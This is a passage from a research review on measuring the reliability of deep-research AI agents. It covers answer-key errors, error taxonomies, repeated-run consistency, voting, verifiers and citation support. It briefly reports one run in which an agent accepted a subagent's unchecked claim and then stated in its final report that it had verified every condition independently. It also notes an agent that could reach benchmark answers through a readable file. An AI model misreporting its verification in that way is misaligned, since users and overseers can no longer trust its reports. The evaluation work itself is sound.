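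Zhao and colleagues give better evidence of actual errors. They used FineVerify to flag questions in a random sample of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, then reviewed the flagged questions by hand and confirmed that 10 were faulty. Some official answers did not meet every condition, and some questions had more than one valid answer. One question treated two people with the same name as the same person. All of these questions had already passed the human check. The sample suggests an error rate of roughly 3–9%, and the true rate could be higher, because the method finds only faults that the model's own answers expose. If 5% of BrowseComp questions were faulty, that would be about 63 questions, while the top four single-agent scores differ by only about 14.

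Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe eight problems in BrowseComp's answer key that they noticed while grading. Most concern spelling, punctuation or alternative names, and the grading model accepted these variants. One question has a second valid answer because a clue about a "school" does not specify what kind. The researchers did not check every question, so there may be more problems.

The evidence for GAIA is weaker. *OWL* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system, attributes 9.62% of the system's failures on GAIA to ambiguous language or questions. That would be five questions, since the reported percentages fit a total of 52 failures. The developers classified their own system's mistakes, so these are not confirmed errors in the answer key.

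Correcting a benchmark's answer key makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. Zhao and colleagues corrected the faults in their sample and also reported results on a separate, uncorrected set.

### What a trustworthy score must disclose

Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe their scores as measurements of a model and scaffold under a specified protocol. For someone else to interpret or repeat such a measurement, the developer needs to disclose at least the following:

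| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| System | Every model and its version, the reasoning effort, scaffold, tools and limits on steps or tokens |
| Questions | The exact set, whether its answers are public, the date of the test and any corrections to the key |
| Attempts | The number of runs, their average and range, and the rule for retries or choosing an answer |
| Leaks | The sites and terms blocked, the method for checking trajectories, and the scores before and after |
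| Grading | The program or model that marks the answers, and its instructions |
| Cost | Total spending, including retries and checks |

Outsiders also need trajectories to verify what the developer discloses about leaks and shortcuts. Commercial agents often provide only a final report and a list of sources, which aren't enough to show how the agent reached its answer. But full trajectories contain benchmark questions and sometimes their answers, so publishing the trajectories can cause another leak. Han and colleagues suggest that companies that won't release full trajectories publish abstracts instead, which would reveal less but also give outsiders less to check.

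## Where in a run do errors arise?

Researchers have to read trajectories to find which step of a run went wrong, because a benchmark score does not show it. Several groups did so in 2026, but they use many different terms for the errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than sixty named types of error from 27 papers on agents.

Two of the most detailed studies seem to disagree about how closely correct answers depend on runs without errors. Yu and colleagues looked for errors of judgment and found that the share of runs without one usually nearly matched the share of correct answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found harmful errors in more than a third of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

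### Faulty tool calls

Yu and colleagues distinguish the system-level errors described in the first section from task-level errors, which are mistakes in judgment that can occur even when every tool works. To find system-level errors, they used a program to extract each tool call and the reasoning before it, then had GPT-5 judge whether the call suited the agent's purpose. The table shows the results for MiroThinker-30B on 103 GAIA questions and 100 BrowseComp questions.

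| System-level error | Example | GAIA (steps) | BrowseComp (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The agent leaves out a closing tag, so the scaffold can't read the request. | 3 | 22 |
| Nonexistent tool | The agent calls "browse", which is not on its list of tools. | 232 | 109 |
| Invalid input | The agent gives the web search a setting that belongs to a Wikipedia tool. | 34 | 4 |
| Wrong tool for the action | The agent pastes a web address into the search box. | 1,227 | 434 |
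| Wrong tool for the subject | The agent looks up a preprint's ID number on Wikipedia. | 1,163 | 72 |
| Unusable query | The agent searches for "find info". | 349 | 114 |
| Unreadable page | The link is dead, or the site blocks automated visitors. | 130 | 397 |
| Other | | 7 | 10 |
| No error | | 1,217 | 3,504 |

These counts help explain why the agent got 63% of the GAIA questions right but only 17% on BrowseComp, even though far fewer of its GAIA steps were error-free. About three-quarters of the GAIA errors were wrong choices of tool, which often wasted a step without making the final answer wrong. The agent still made about 12 error-free steps per GAIA question, and most of those questions take a person ten steps or fewer. On BrowseComp it made about 35 error-free steps per question, but a correctly written search doesn't help if the agent is looking in the wrong place, and BrowseComp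 questions can have hundreds of possible answers.

The GAIA count may be too high. Yu and colleagues describe an agent with two tools, search and fetch, but their instructions to GPT-5 list seven, including tools for Wikipedia and archived pages. If the agent lacked some of these, GPT-5 may have faulted it for not using them.

### Faults of judgment during a search

GPT-5 checked whole runs by MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini for task-level errors on four tests: GAIA, BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and xbench-DeepSearch. The table shows the totals for each model's 403 runs. The examples are variations on the census question about towns A and B.

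| Task-level error | Example | MiroThinker-30B (runs) | GPT-5-mini (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | The agent opens the official table, which gives 21,090 for town B, but keeps using 23,310. | 50 | 6 |
| Reliance on snippets | The agent takes 23,310 from a search result without opening the page. | 34 | 38 |
| Premature stopping | Asked to list every town that grew by 10%, the agent stops after the first page of the table. | 18 | 174 |
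| Fruitless path | The agent spends several steps on the directory's pages about local shops. | 26 | 5 |
| Poor queries | The agent keeps searching for "fast-growing town" with small changes in wording. | 79 | 67 |
| None | | 198 | 113 |

GPT-5-mini's main weakness was stopping too soon, which it did in 75 of 100 runs on xbench-DeepSearch alone. MiroThinker continued searching, but often used poor queries or overlooked information it had found. In Yu and colleagues' example of poor queries, an agent looking for a band and a music video searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, videos about a mother's grief and various national tragedies. It never settled on a candidate or opened a useful page.

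GPT-5-mini wrote poor queries nearly as often as MiroThinker, though Yu and colleagues present them as a particular weakness of MiroThinker. They were the most common fault for both models on BrowseComp. The models differed more in how often they stopped too early and how often they ignored evidence. These differences may be connected, since an agent that stops after a few steps has less evidence to ignore and less time to get lost. If GPT-5-mini searched for longer, it might make more of MiroThinker's mistakes.

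### Faults in writing a report

Reports can go wrong in other ways. Yu and colleagues looked for three faults in 100 reports from each of two open systems:

| Fault | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 (reports) | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected contradictions | 10 | 23 |
| Invented synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| None | 44 | 13 |

One task was to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. The agent found a figure of $295 million for direct spending at one airport, but its report gave $153 million without mentioning the difference, which is a neglected contradiction. The report also gave precise job and income figures from several studies the agent had never managed to open. This is invented synthesis, which means filling gaps in the evidence with plausible material.

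The airport report stayed on its subject, but an agent can also gradually lose sight of what the user asked for, which is called goal drift. For example, if a user asks for a one-page comparison of how fast towns A and B grew, an agent that has read many local history pages might write a long account of the towns' industries instead.

Yu and colleagues suggest that Open Deep Research drifts because the user's instructions get lost among the material it collects, while Step Deep Research invents facts to fill out a report's expected structure. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. The systems also use different models, so the difference can't be attributed to their scaffolds alone. The two systems scored 53.6 and 48.0 out of 100 on a separate measure of overall report quality, a much smaller gap than that between their 44 and 13 fault-free reports.

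### When an unsupported claim becomes a premise

Wang and colleagues studied how a mistake affects the rest of a run. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 tasks from GAIA, xbench and BrowseComp, using each model in both the MiroFlow and OAgent scaffolds, which produced 2,790 trajectories. They then split each trajectory into spans, groups of consecutive steps with one immediate aim, such as checking a date.

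Two language models proposed errors in each trajectory. Two human experts then checked the proposals against the full record and changed or added labels. A span counted as an error only if the agent introduced, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected its path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected did not count.

By this standard, 67.7% of the runs contained a harmful error. Errors of this kind appeared in 97.3% of runs that gave a wrong answer and 36.9% of runs that gave a right one. These figures imply that about half of all runs gave a wrong answer, and that about 27% of the runs with a harmful error still gave a right one.

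One failed run shows how an error can spread. The question described a snooker match by the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. In the first span, the agent suggested the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking most of these conditions. It soon called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong had turned professional. The year fit, but the condition was about the loser, and Zhao had won. The agent then spent three spans researching the referee of this match and never looked for a different match.

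The clearest contradiction came in the seventh span, where the agent applied a fact about the winner to the loser, but the error that led to it was in the first span. The searches about the referee would have been reasonable if the agent had had the right match. An auditor that checks each span separately could therefore find the contradiction but miss its cause.

In another run, the agent had to identify an essay whose author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A subagent named a historian and said that the number of talks matched, but the log contained no searches by the subagent, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim and named the correct essay, but it wrote in its final report that it had independently verified every condition.

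*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial agents also used much less of what they retrieved late in a run than of what they retrieved early, even when the later material was more relevant. It examined six systems, including those of OpenAI and Google, on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce unsupported claims. But in the five systems that exposed their planning, only 0.2–1.8% of actions clearly rested on an earlier false claim. This measure is narrower than Wang and colleagues' because it covers only planned actions, not later claims or the final answer.

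### Which stages carry the most risk

Wang and colleagues also labeled each span by what the agent was doing. Searching was the most common activity, but only 2.9% of search spans contained an error. The rate was 60.5% when the agent was choosing between candidates or committing to an answer, and 51.8% when it was writing the final answer.

The definition of an error explains part of this gap. It covers acting on an unsupported judgment, which agents mostly do when they decide or write, but not a failed search. The figures show where agents commit to a mistake, even if an earlier poor search caused it.

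*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines errors differently and finds a larger share of them in searching. Two people compared failed runs by a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent with human solutions to the same tasks and recorded 555 errors. The largest group were errors in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or searching too generally. Errors in reasoning came next, often in the form of a premature conclusion.

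Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, looked for the earliest decisive error in 1,243 failed runs by eight open models. They treat premature stopping and poor queries as symptoms and ask what caused them. An agent might stop early because it has settled on a candidate that fits only some of the clues, or because it has overlooked an important source. Both errors could be labelled "premature stopping", but they call for different remedies.

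The most common decisive error, in 27.2% of the failures, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by choosing one too early or discarding the right one. Not looking for key evidence accounted for only 22.8%, and accepting an answer that broke one of the question's conditions accounted for 19.1%. In a quarter of all the failures, the right answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

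The causes of failure varied with how much an agent searched. Missing evidence caused 29–33% of failures among the models that searched least, compared with 16–19% among those that searched most, which more often mishandled candidates or ignored conditions. With only eight models, other differences between them could explain some of this. Still, the pattern may explain why the studies disagree about searching, since more searching can supply missing evidence but also leave the agent with more candidates to track.

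The studies also differ on whether errors come early or late. Liang and colleagues placed 45.9% of the decisive errors in the last third of the run. Zhan and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's and Google's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third. This is partly to be expected, because an early error can affect more later steps. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, first errors were especially common near the beginning and the end.

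In Liang and colleagues' study, agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error and wrote almost half of all their text after it. Catching the error as it happened could avoid much of this work.

### Tracing errors automatically

Each of Wang and colleagues' seven experts spent more than 300 hours reading trajectories. To automate the work, the researchers built DRIFT, a program that uses language models to follow an agent's claims through a finished run.

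DRIFT begins by making a ledger of the claims that matter to the answer. Each entry has the form

*c* = (*a*, *i*, *b*, *U*, *τ*, *σ*)

where *a* is the claim, *i* is the span that introduces it, *b* is the first span in which it affects the agent's work, and *U* is the set of later spans that use it. The type *τ* shows whether the claim concerns, for example, a person, a condition or a calculation, and the status *σ* shows whether it is still a guess or part of the final answer.

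Suppose the agent in the census example skips step 4 and calculates town B's growth from the directory's figure. If each step is one span, *a* is "Town B had 23,310 people in 2020", *i* is step 3, *b* is step 5 and *U* contains steps 5 and 6.

Next, DRIFT compares each claim with the evidence in the trajectory and labels its support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The directory's snippet gives weak support, because it includes the number but not the area the number covers. Specialized checkers then examine doubtful claims and can clear those that did no harm. Finally, DRIFT traces where the agent relied on the remaining claims. In this example, it should mark the calculation and the answer as errors, but not the search in step 3, because finding a doubtful number does no harm until the agent relies on it.

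Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on TELBench, a set of 1,000 of their annotated trajectories. The F1 score in the table penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. For comparison, the same models read each trajectory once and listed the errors directly.

| Model | F1, one reading (%) | F1, DRIFT (%) | First error found, one reading (%) | First error found, DRIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
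| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

Following claims clearly helps, but even the best version missed the first error in about three-quarters of the runs. On the 400 hardest runs, it found the first error only 12% of the time. TELBench also contains only runs with at least one error, so it can't be used to measure how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm about a sound run, which someone using DRIFT to check new research would need to know.

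SearchAuditor, which Liang and colleagues built, found the exact decisive step in 44.9% of failed runs when it used GPT-5.5. The researchers made this easier by telling it that the answer was wrong. They then tested its advice on 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6. Starting again from scratch fixed 9.4% of them. Returning to the step SearchAuditor had identified fixed 17.4% with its advice, but only 5.6% with a general reminder to think carefully. So returning to that step was not enough without specific advice on what to change. In ordinary use, no one would know in advance which runs had failed, and the experiment does not show how often the same advice would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

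### Right answers from flawed runs

The two main studies disagree largely because they define a sound run differently. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had the correct answer when it judged task-level errors, and its instructions defined success as retrieving all the necessary information that matched that answer. A run that reached the right answer through an unsupported step could easily pass. The share of error-free runs would then be close to the share of right answers almost by definition, and the two shares were within five percentage points of each other in seven of the eight combinations of model and test.

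The exception was GPT-5-mini on xbench-DeepSearch. It answered 41% of questions correctly, but GPT-5 judged only 19% of its runs to be free of task-level errors, so at least 22 of its 41 right answers came from runs with such errors. In most of these runs, the error was probably that GPT-5-mini stopped before it had all the evidence.

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) provides a separate check. People used labels from a language model as a guide to review 500 runs by a small Search-R1 agent on each of three question sets. Of the runs with right answers, 19.6% had a flaw on HotpotQA, 43.7% on MuSiQue and 55.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Many relied on a claim with no evidence or on a document that did not support it. The agent and questions were simpler than those in TELBench, but the results make Wang and colleagues' figure of 36.9% more believable.

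An answer is more likely to be correct when the evidence gathered in the run supports it well. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped how evidence passed from one search to the next in 1,350 runs and scored each run on how well that evidence supported the answer. Between a correct and an incorrect run by the same agent, the correct one had the higher score about 85% of the time. Among the exceptions were low-scoring runs in which the agent took the right answer from the model's memory without checking it, and high-scoring runs in which it built a coherent case for the wrong target.

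*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows that an unsupported answer can still be correct. It tested models on pairs of cases that looked identical to them but differed in a hidden fact, so the same unsupported answer would be right in one case and wrong in the other. Of 21 unsupported answers, 11 were right and 10 were wrong. The nearly even split comes from the paired design, so it does not estimate how often agents' unsupported answers are right in general. When a program made the models collect the missing evidence, they corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones.

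### Uncertainty in the labels

Measured error rates depend on who or what labels the errors. Jeon and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of the Search-R1 runs. When it reported an error, it was right 83–98% of the time, but it found only 56–62% of the errors. If GPT-5 also misses many errors, Yu and colleagues' counts of task-level errors are too low. They don't report how often GPT-5 agreed with a human reader. GPT-5 also wrote the Open Deep Research reports that it judged, which could have helped that system in the comparison.

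Human labels are uncertain too. In Wan and colleagues' study, on average only 63% of the errors one annotator recorded overlapped with the other's. Wang and colleagues' experts could see the correct answer, which may have made them more suspicious of failed runs and more forgiving of successful ones. If so, the true share of runs with right answers that were flawed could be above 36.9%. On the other hand, the experts could judge only what was in the logs. In the run about the essay, the subagent may have done searches that the log did not record.

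Another limitation is that both main studies used models from 2025 or early 2026. MiroThinker-30B did far worse on BrowseComp than the leading models do now, so the overall error rates probably no longer apply to the best agents. However, the newer models behind some of Liang and colleagues' runs, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still made the same types of error, mishandling candidates and ignoring conditions.

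However, Liang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their study cannot show how many of the newer models' right answers rest on unsupported claims. They also left out closed models because their method requires the agent's full reasoning. Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning for the leading commercial agents, so these studies are hard to repeat on the systems most people use.

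## How reliable is an agent over many steps and repeated runs?

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the answer, it will complete a run of 50 steps correctly only 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of the time. Catching errors changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right, *n* the number of steps and *c* the share of its errors that the agent catches and corrects. Then

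chance of success = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

If an agent makes an error in 5% of steps, its chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%. If it catches and corrects four in five of those errors, only 1% of steps still contain an error, and its chance of success rises to 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%.

### What the compounding model gets wrong

Real runs don't follow this formula closely, because some steps matter more than others. MiroThinker-30B got most GAIA questions right even though most of its steps contained system-level errors. Choosing the wrong tool usually wastes a step, but trusting the directory's figure in the census example reverses the answer.

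The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every step of every task carries the same risk. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it would complete about 50% of 50-step tasks, because all its errors fall in one half of the tasks. Dependence between errors can also lower the completion rate. An agent that settles on the wrong snooker match will probably make more mistakes because of it, and a long record of failed searches makes some models more likely to give up.

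The model therefore predicts an agent's score poorly from its error rate per step, but it shows why checking matters more in longer runs. Over 10 steps, catching four in five errors raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. Over 50 steps, it makes success nearly eight times as likely. To succeed 90% of the time over 50 steps, an agent could leave a fatal error uncorrected in at most about one step in 475.

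### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs avoid the problem of deciding which steps matter, because they measure the result directly. While pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p* in independent runs,

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Two agents can have the same average score across a benchmark's tasks on single runs but very different values of pass^k, the probability of completing a task in all k runs. For example, one agent might always complete the same eight of ten tasks and never the other two, while another completes each task with probability 0.8 on each independent run. Both average 80% on single runs, but as k grows, the first agent's pass^k stays at 0.8 while the second's falls toward zero.

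| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

If an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time, a user can learn which tasks not to give it. An erratic agent may fail on any task, but running it again will usually produce a right answer, if the user can recognize one.

Researchers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is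 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸ = 16.8%. The estimate is right on average across many sets of ten runs, but any one set can be far off. Nine successes would give an estimate of 20%, and ten would give 100%. Estimates of pass^k are much more trustworthy when *n* is well above *k*.

The corresponding estimate of pass@k counts the groups with at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k means the agent can find some solutions but doesn't find them consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those the agent completes in every run, in only some runs, and in none. The share completed in only some runs equals pass@n minus pass^n.

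That gap is still large for many agents. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores are two to three times lower when all three runs must succeed than when only one must. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on analytical tasks in three tiers, "go", "divert" and "stop", and finds that consistency depends on both the model and the tier. GPT-6 Astra got each "stop" task right either all three times or not at all, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were equal. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 11.1%.

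### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most detailed study of repeated runs. It tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests were GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer service test in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

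The agents attempted each task under several conditions:

- They ran the original task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.
- They ran five rephrased versions, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- They worked with a program that injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of their tool calls.
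- They worked with altered data formats, such as dates written in a different style.
- After each task, they rated their confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

To measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently, the researchers calculate

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. The steady agent described above therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With only five runs per task, some agreement is due to luck, so the erratic agent's measured score would average about 0.49.

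An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that scored a task zero unless all its runs had the same result. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. They also blocked three ways their agent could access GAIA's answers, including a file in a directory it could open, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The agent was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general-purpose agent, so some of the leaderboard's earlier GAIA scores for it may be too high.

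The table shows the corrected GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the same accuracy and overall score.

| Measure | Range across 15 agents | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9–79.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58–0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.62–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.91–1.00 | 0.96 |
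| Accuracy kept when questions are rephrased | 0.66–1.00 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38–0.97 | 0.88 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.57–0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.85 | 0.79 |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource consistency on GAIA, which implies that the standard deviation of its costs across repeated runs of the same question was about half the average.

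### How consistent the results are

Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same question disagree, with one right and one wrong. With a score of *C* from five runs per question, this chance is

*D* = (5/4) × (1 − *C*)/2

*D* is 25% for GPT-5.5 and ranges from 10% to 26% across all 15 agents. It does not account for the content of wrong answers, so two runs that fail in different ways count as agreeing.

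A high outcome consistency score can also mean that an agent consistently fails, so it doesn't show how often repeated runs are all right. The least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both scored 0.84. The chance that two runs are both right equals accuracy minus *D*/2, which is about 8% for the least accurate agent and 74% for the most accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of progress produced only small gains in reliability. They designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 for overall reliability on τ-bench, while Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 0.81 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools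 makes consistent behavior easier, while GAIA's open-ended web tasks can go wrong in more ways. Deep research is closer to GAIA in this respect.

They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that weaker models fail the hard questions every time, while stronger ones solve them in some runs.

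### Tool faults and rephrased questions

Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their GAIA accuracy when the program injected faults, but this is limited evidence of robustness because few of the faults reached the agents. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues describe, the program retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only 10.5% of the injected faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) get through, affecting about 2% of all calls. The test also leaves out less obvious problems, such as a page that loads but lacks the relevant table.

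Rephrasing the questions lowered accuracy more. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy, which would reduce its score from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret a rephrased question slightly differently and start a different search, and that later steps can then magnify the misunderstanding.

However, some rephrased questions may not have kept exactly the same meaning. One example in the paper changes "the most recent census data available" to "recent census data". GAIA questions depend on details like this, and the only filters the researchers describe removed formatting errors and very short texts. The effect of wording is probably real, since it varied widely between models given the same questions, but its size is uncertain.

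### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An agent's stated confidence can be useful in two ways. It can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It can also separate right answers from wrong ones by being higher for the right ones. Confidence can have one of these properties without the other. If an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers.

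The study measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models are generally the best calibrated. On GAIA, however, newer models have not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and some recent ones are worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest separation score, 0.57, so its confidence would give users almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

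These results depend on asking the agent to rate itself after the run. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can't inspect the model's internal probabilities. A separate checker might do better.

### Would enough capability make reliability irrelevant?

As long as agents make mistakes, it matters whether they fail on the same identifiable tasks each time or on different ones. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that developers should simply make agents more capable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. They accept this argument for perfectly accurate agents but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

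In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a weaker form of the objection, that people might tolerate even unpredictable failures at 99% accuracy. They think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The compounding formula partly supports this view. An agent with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure, compared with 90% for an agent with 99.9% accuracy.

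In the same essay, the researchers acknowledge that a straight-line projection of the trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but they give no data to support that expectation.

How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a tool can be useful with moderate reliability if a person reviews its output. This applies to most deep research, but only if the reader can tell which parts need checking, which is harder when correct and incorrect output are poorly separated.

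The paper acknowledges other limits. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold could produce a different pattern. Turning off random sampling may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The choice of measures and their equal weights in the overall score are partly subjective. The GAIA result is better evidence about particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording and uninformative confidence, than about overall progress over two years.

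### Voting among several runs

The simplest remedy for inconsistency is to run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If the erratic agent runs five times on each task, at least three runs succeed 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single run. The steady agent stays at 80% because it fails the same two tasks in every run. Voting can also lower accuracy. If an agent gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote among five runs is right only 32% of the time.

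Taking the consensus of 64 runs raised the GAIA score of OpenAI's deep research agent by about five points, to 72.57%. OpenAI reported increases from 74.29% to 78.66% at Level 1 and from 69.06% to 73.21% at Level 2, which implies a larger gain of roughly ten points at Level 3. The consensus was still wrong on about 27% of the questions. More runs would be unlikely to correct those answers, since the agent tended to reach a wrong answer or gave no answer clearly more often than the others.

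Voting over 64 runs also costs about 64 times as much as a single run, and most of the benefit normally comes from the first few runs.

### Choosing an answer with a verifier

A verifier is a model or program that examines the candidate answers and picks one. It can choose a correct answer that only one run found, which a vote would normally discard. Pass@k is the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of *k* answers.

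In the FineVerify study with GPT-5-mini, the verifier achieved about 96% of the possible gain from pass@1 to pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, while a majority vote gained nothing. The verifier achieved only 41% of the possible gain on DeepSearchQA, 38% on xbench-DeepSearch and 34% on GAIA's search questions.

The difference probably reflects how easy the answers are to check. A BrowseComp-Plus question lists several conditions, and a verifier can test each candidate against all of them. Checking a GAIA answer may require repeating the calculation or the search. If the verifier relies on the same misleading page as the agent, it may approve the agent's mistake.

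### Declining to answer

An agent can also improve the accuracy of the answers it gives by withholding the doubtful ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and withholds the 30 answers it is least confident in. If 20 of those are wrong, 60 of the remaining 70 are right, and accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. If its confidence is uninformative, about nine of the 30 will be wrong, and accuracy will stay at about 70%.

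Rabanser and colleagues found that most models could modestly improve their GAIA accuracy by withholding their least confident results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did especially well. On τ-bench, this was mostly no better than withholding results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a modest benefit. An agent therefore needs testing on the kind of task it will do before anyone sets a confidence threshold for it.

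Agreement between runs is another signal of reliability, and it doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment. If the erratic agent answers only when three runs agree, it answers about 52% of tasks and is right on at least 98% of those. It withholds an answer on the rest, though a single run would have got most of them right. The rule doesn't catch the steady agent's errors if it gives the same wrong answer each time. For example, three runs that rely on the same business directory will agree that town B grew by 26.0%.

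Voting and agreement are harder to apply to reports, because two reports on the same question can differ in wording, coverage and hundreds of statements. A user could still run the agent twice and compare the main figures and conclusions. Disagreements would show where to check first, but the user would still need to open the sources even if the reports agreed.

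## Are the reports accurate, and do their citations support them?

The pages cited in a report usually exist and cover the right subject, but they support the exact claim much less often. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that at least 94% of the leading models' links worked, while only 39–77% of the citations supported the claims attached to them.

Citation support differs from accuracy, because a true statement can cite a source that doesn't support it and a false statement can repeat an error in its source. Most studies measure citation support, since checking a statement against one page is much easier than establishing whether it is true.

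### How graders assess a report

A program can grade a GAIA answer by comparing a few words with a key. Reports are harder to grade because two good ones on the same question can have little in common. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark with more than 2,500 criteria written by experts, adds that the information a report depends on often changes.

One approach is to give a judge, usually a language model, a rubric to mark line by line. Suppose a user asks for a report on which town in the census example grew faster, and the agent relies on the business directory's figure for town B:

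| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives town B's 2020 population as 21,090 | 1.0 | Fail |
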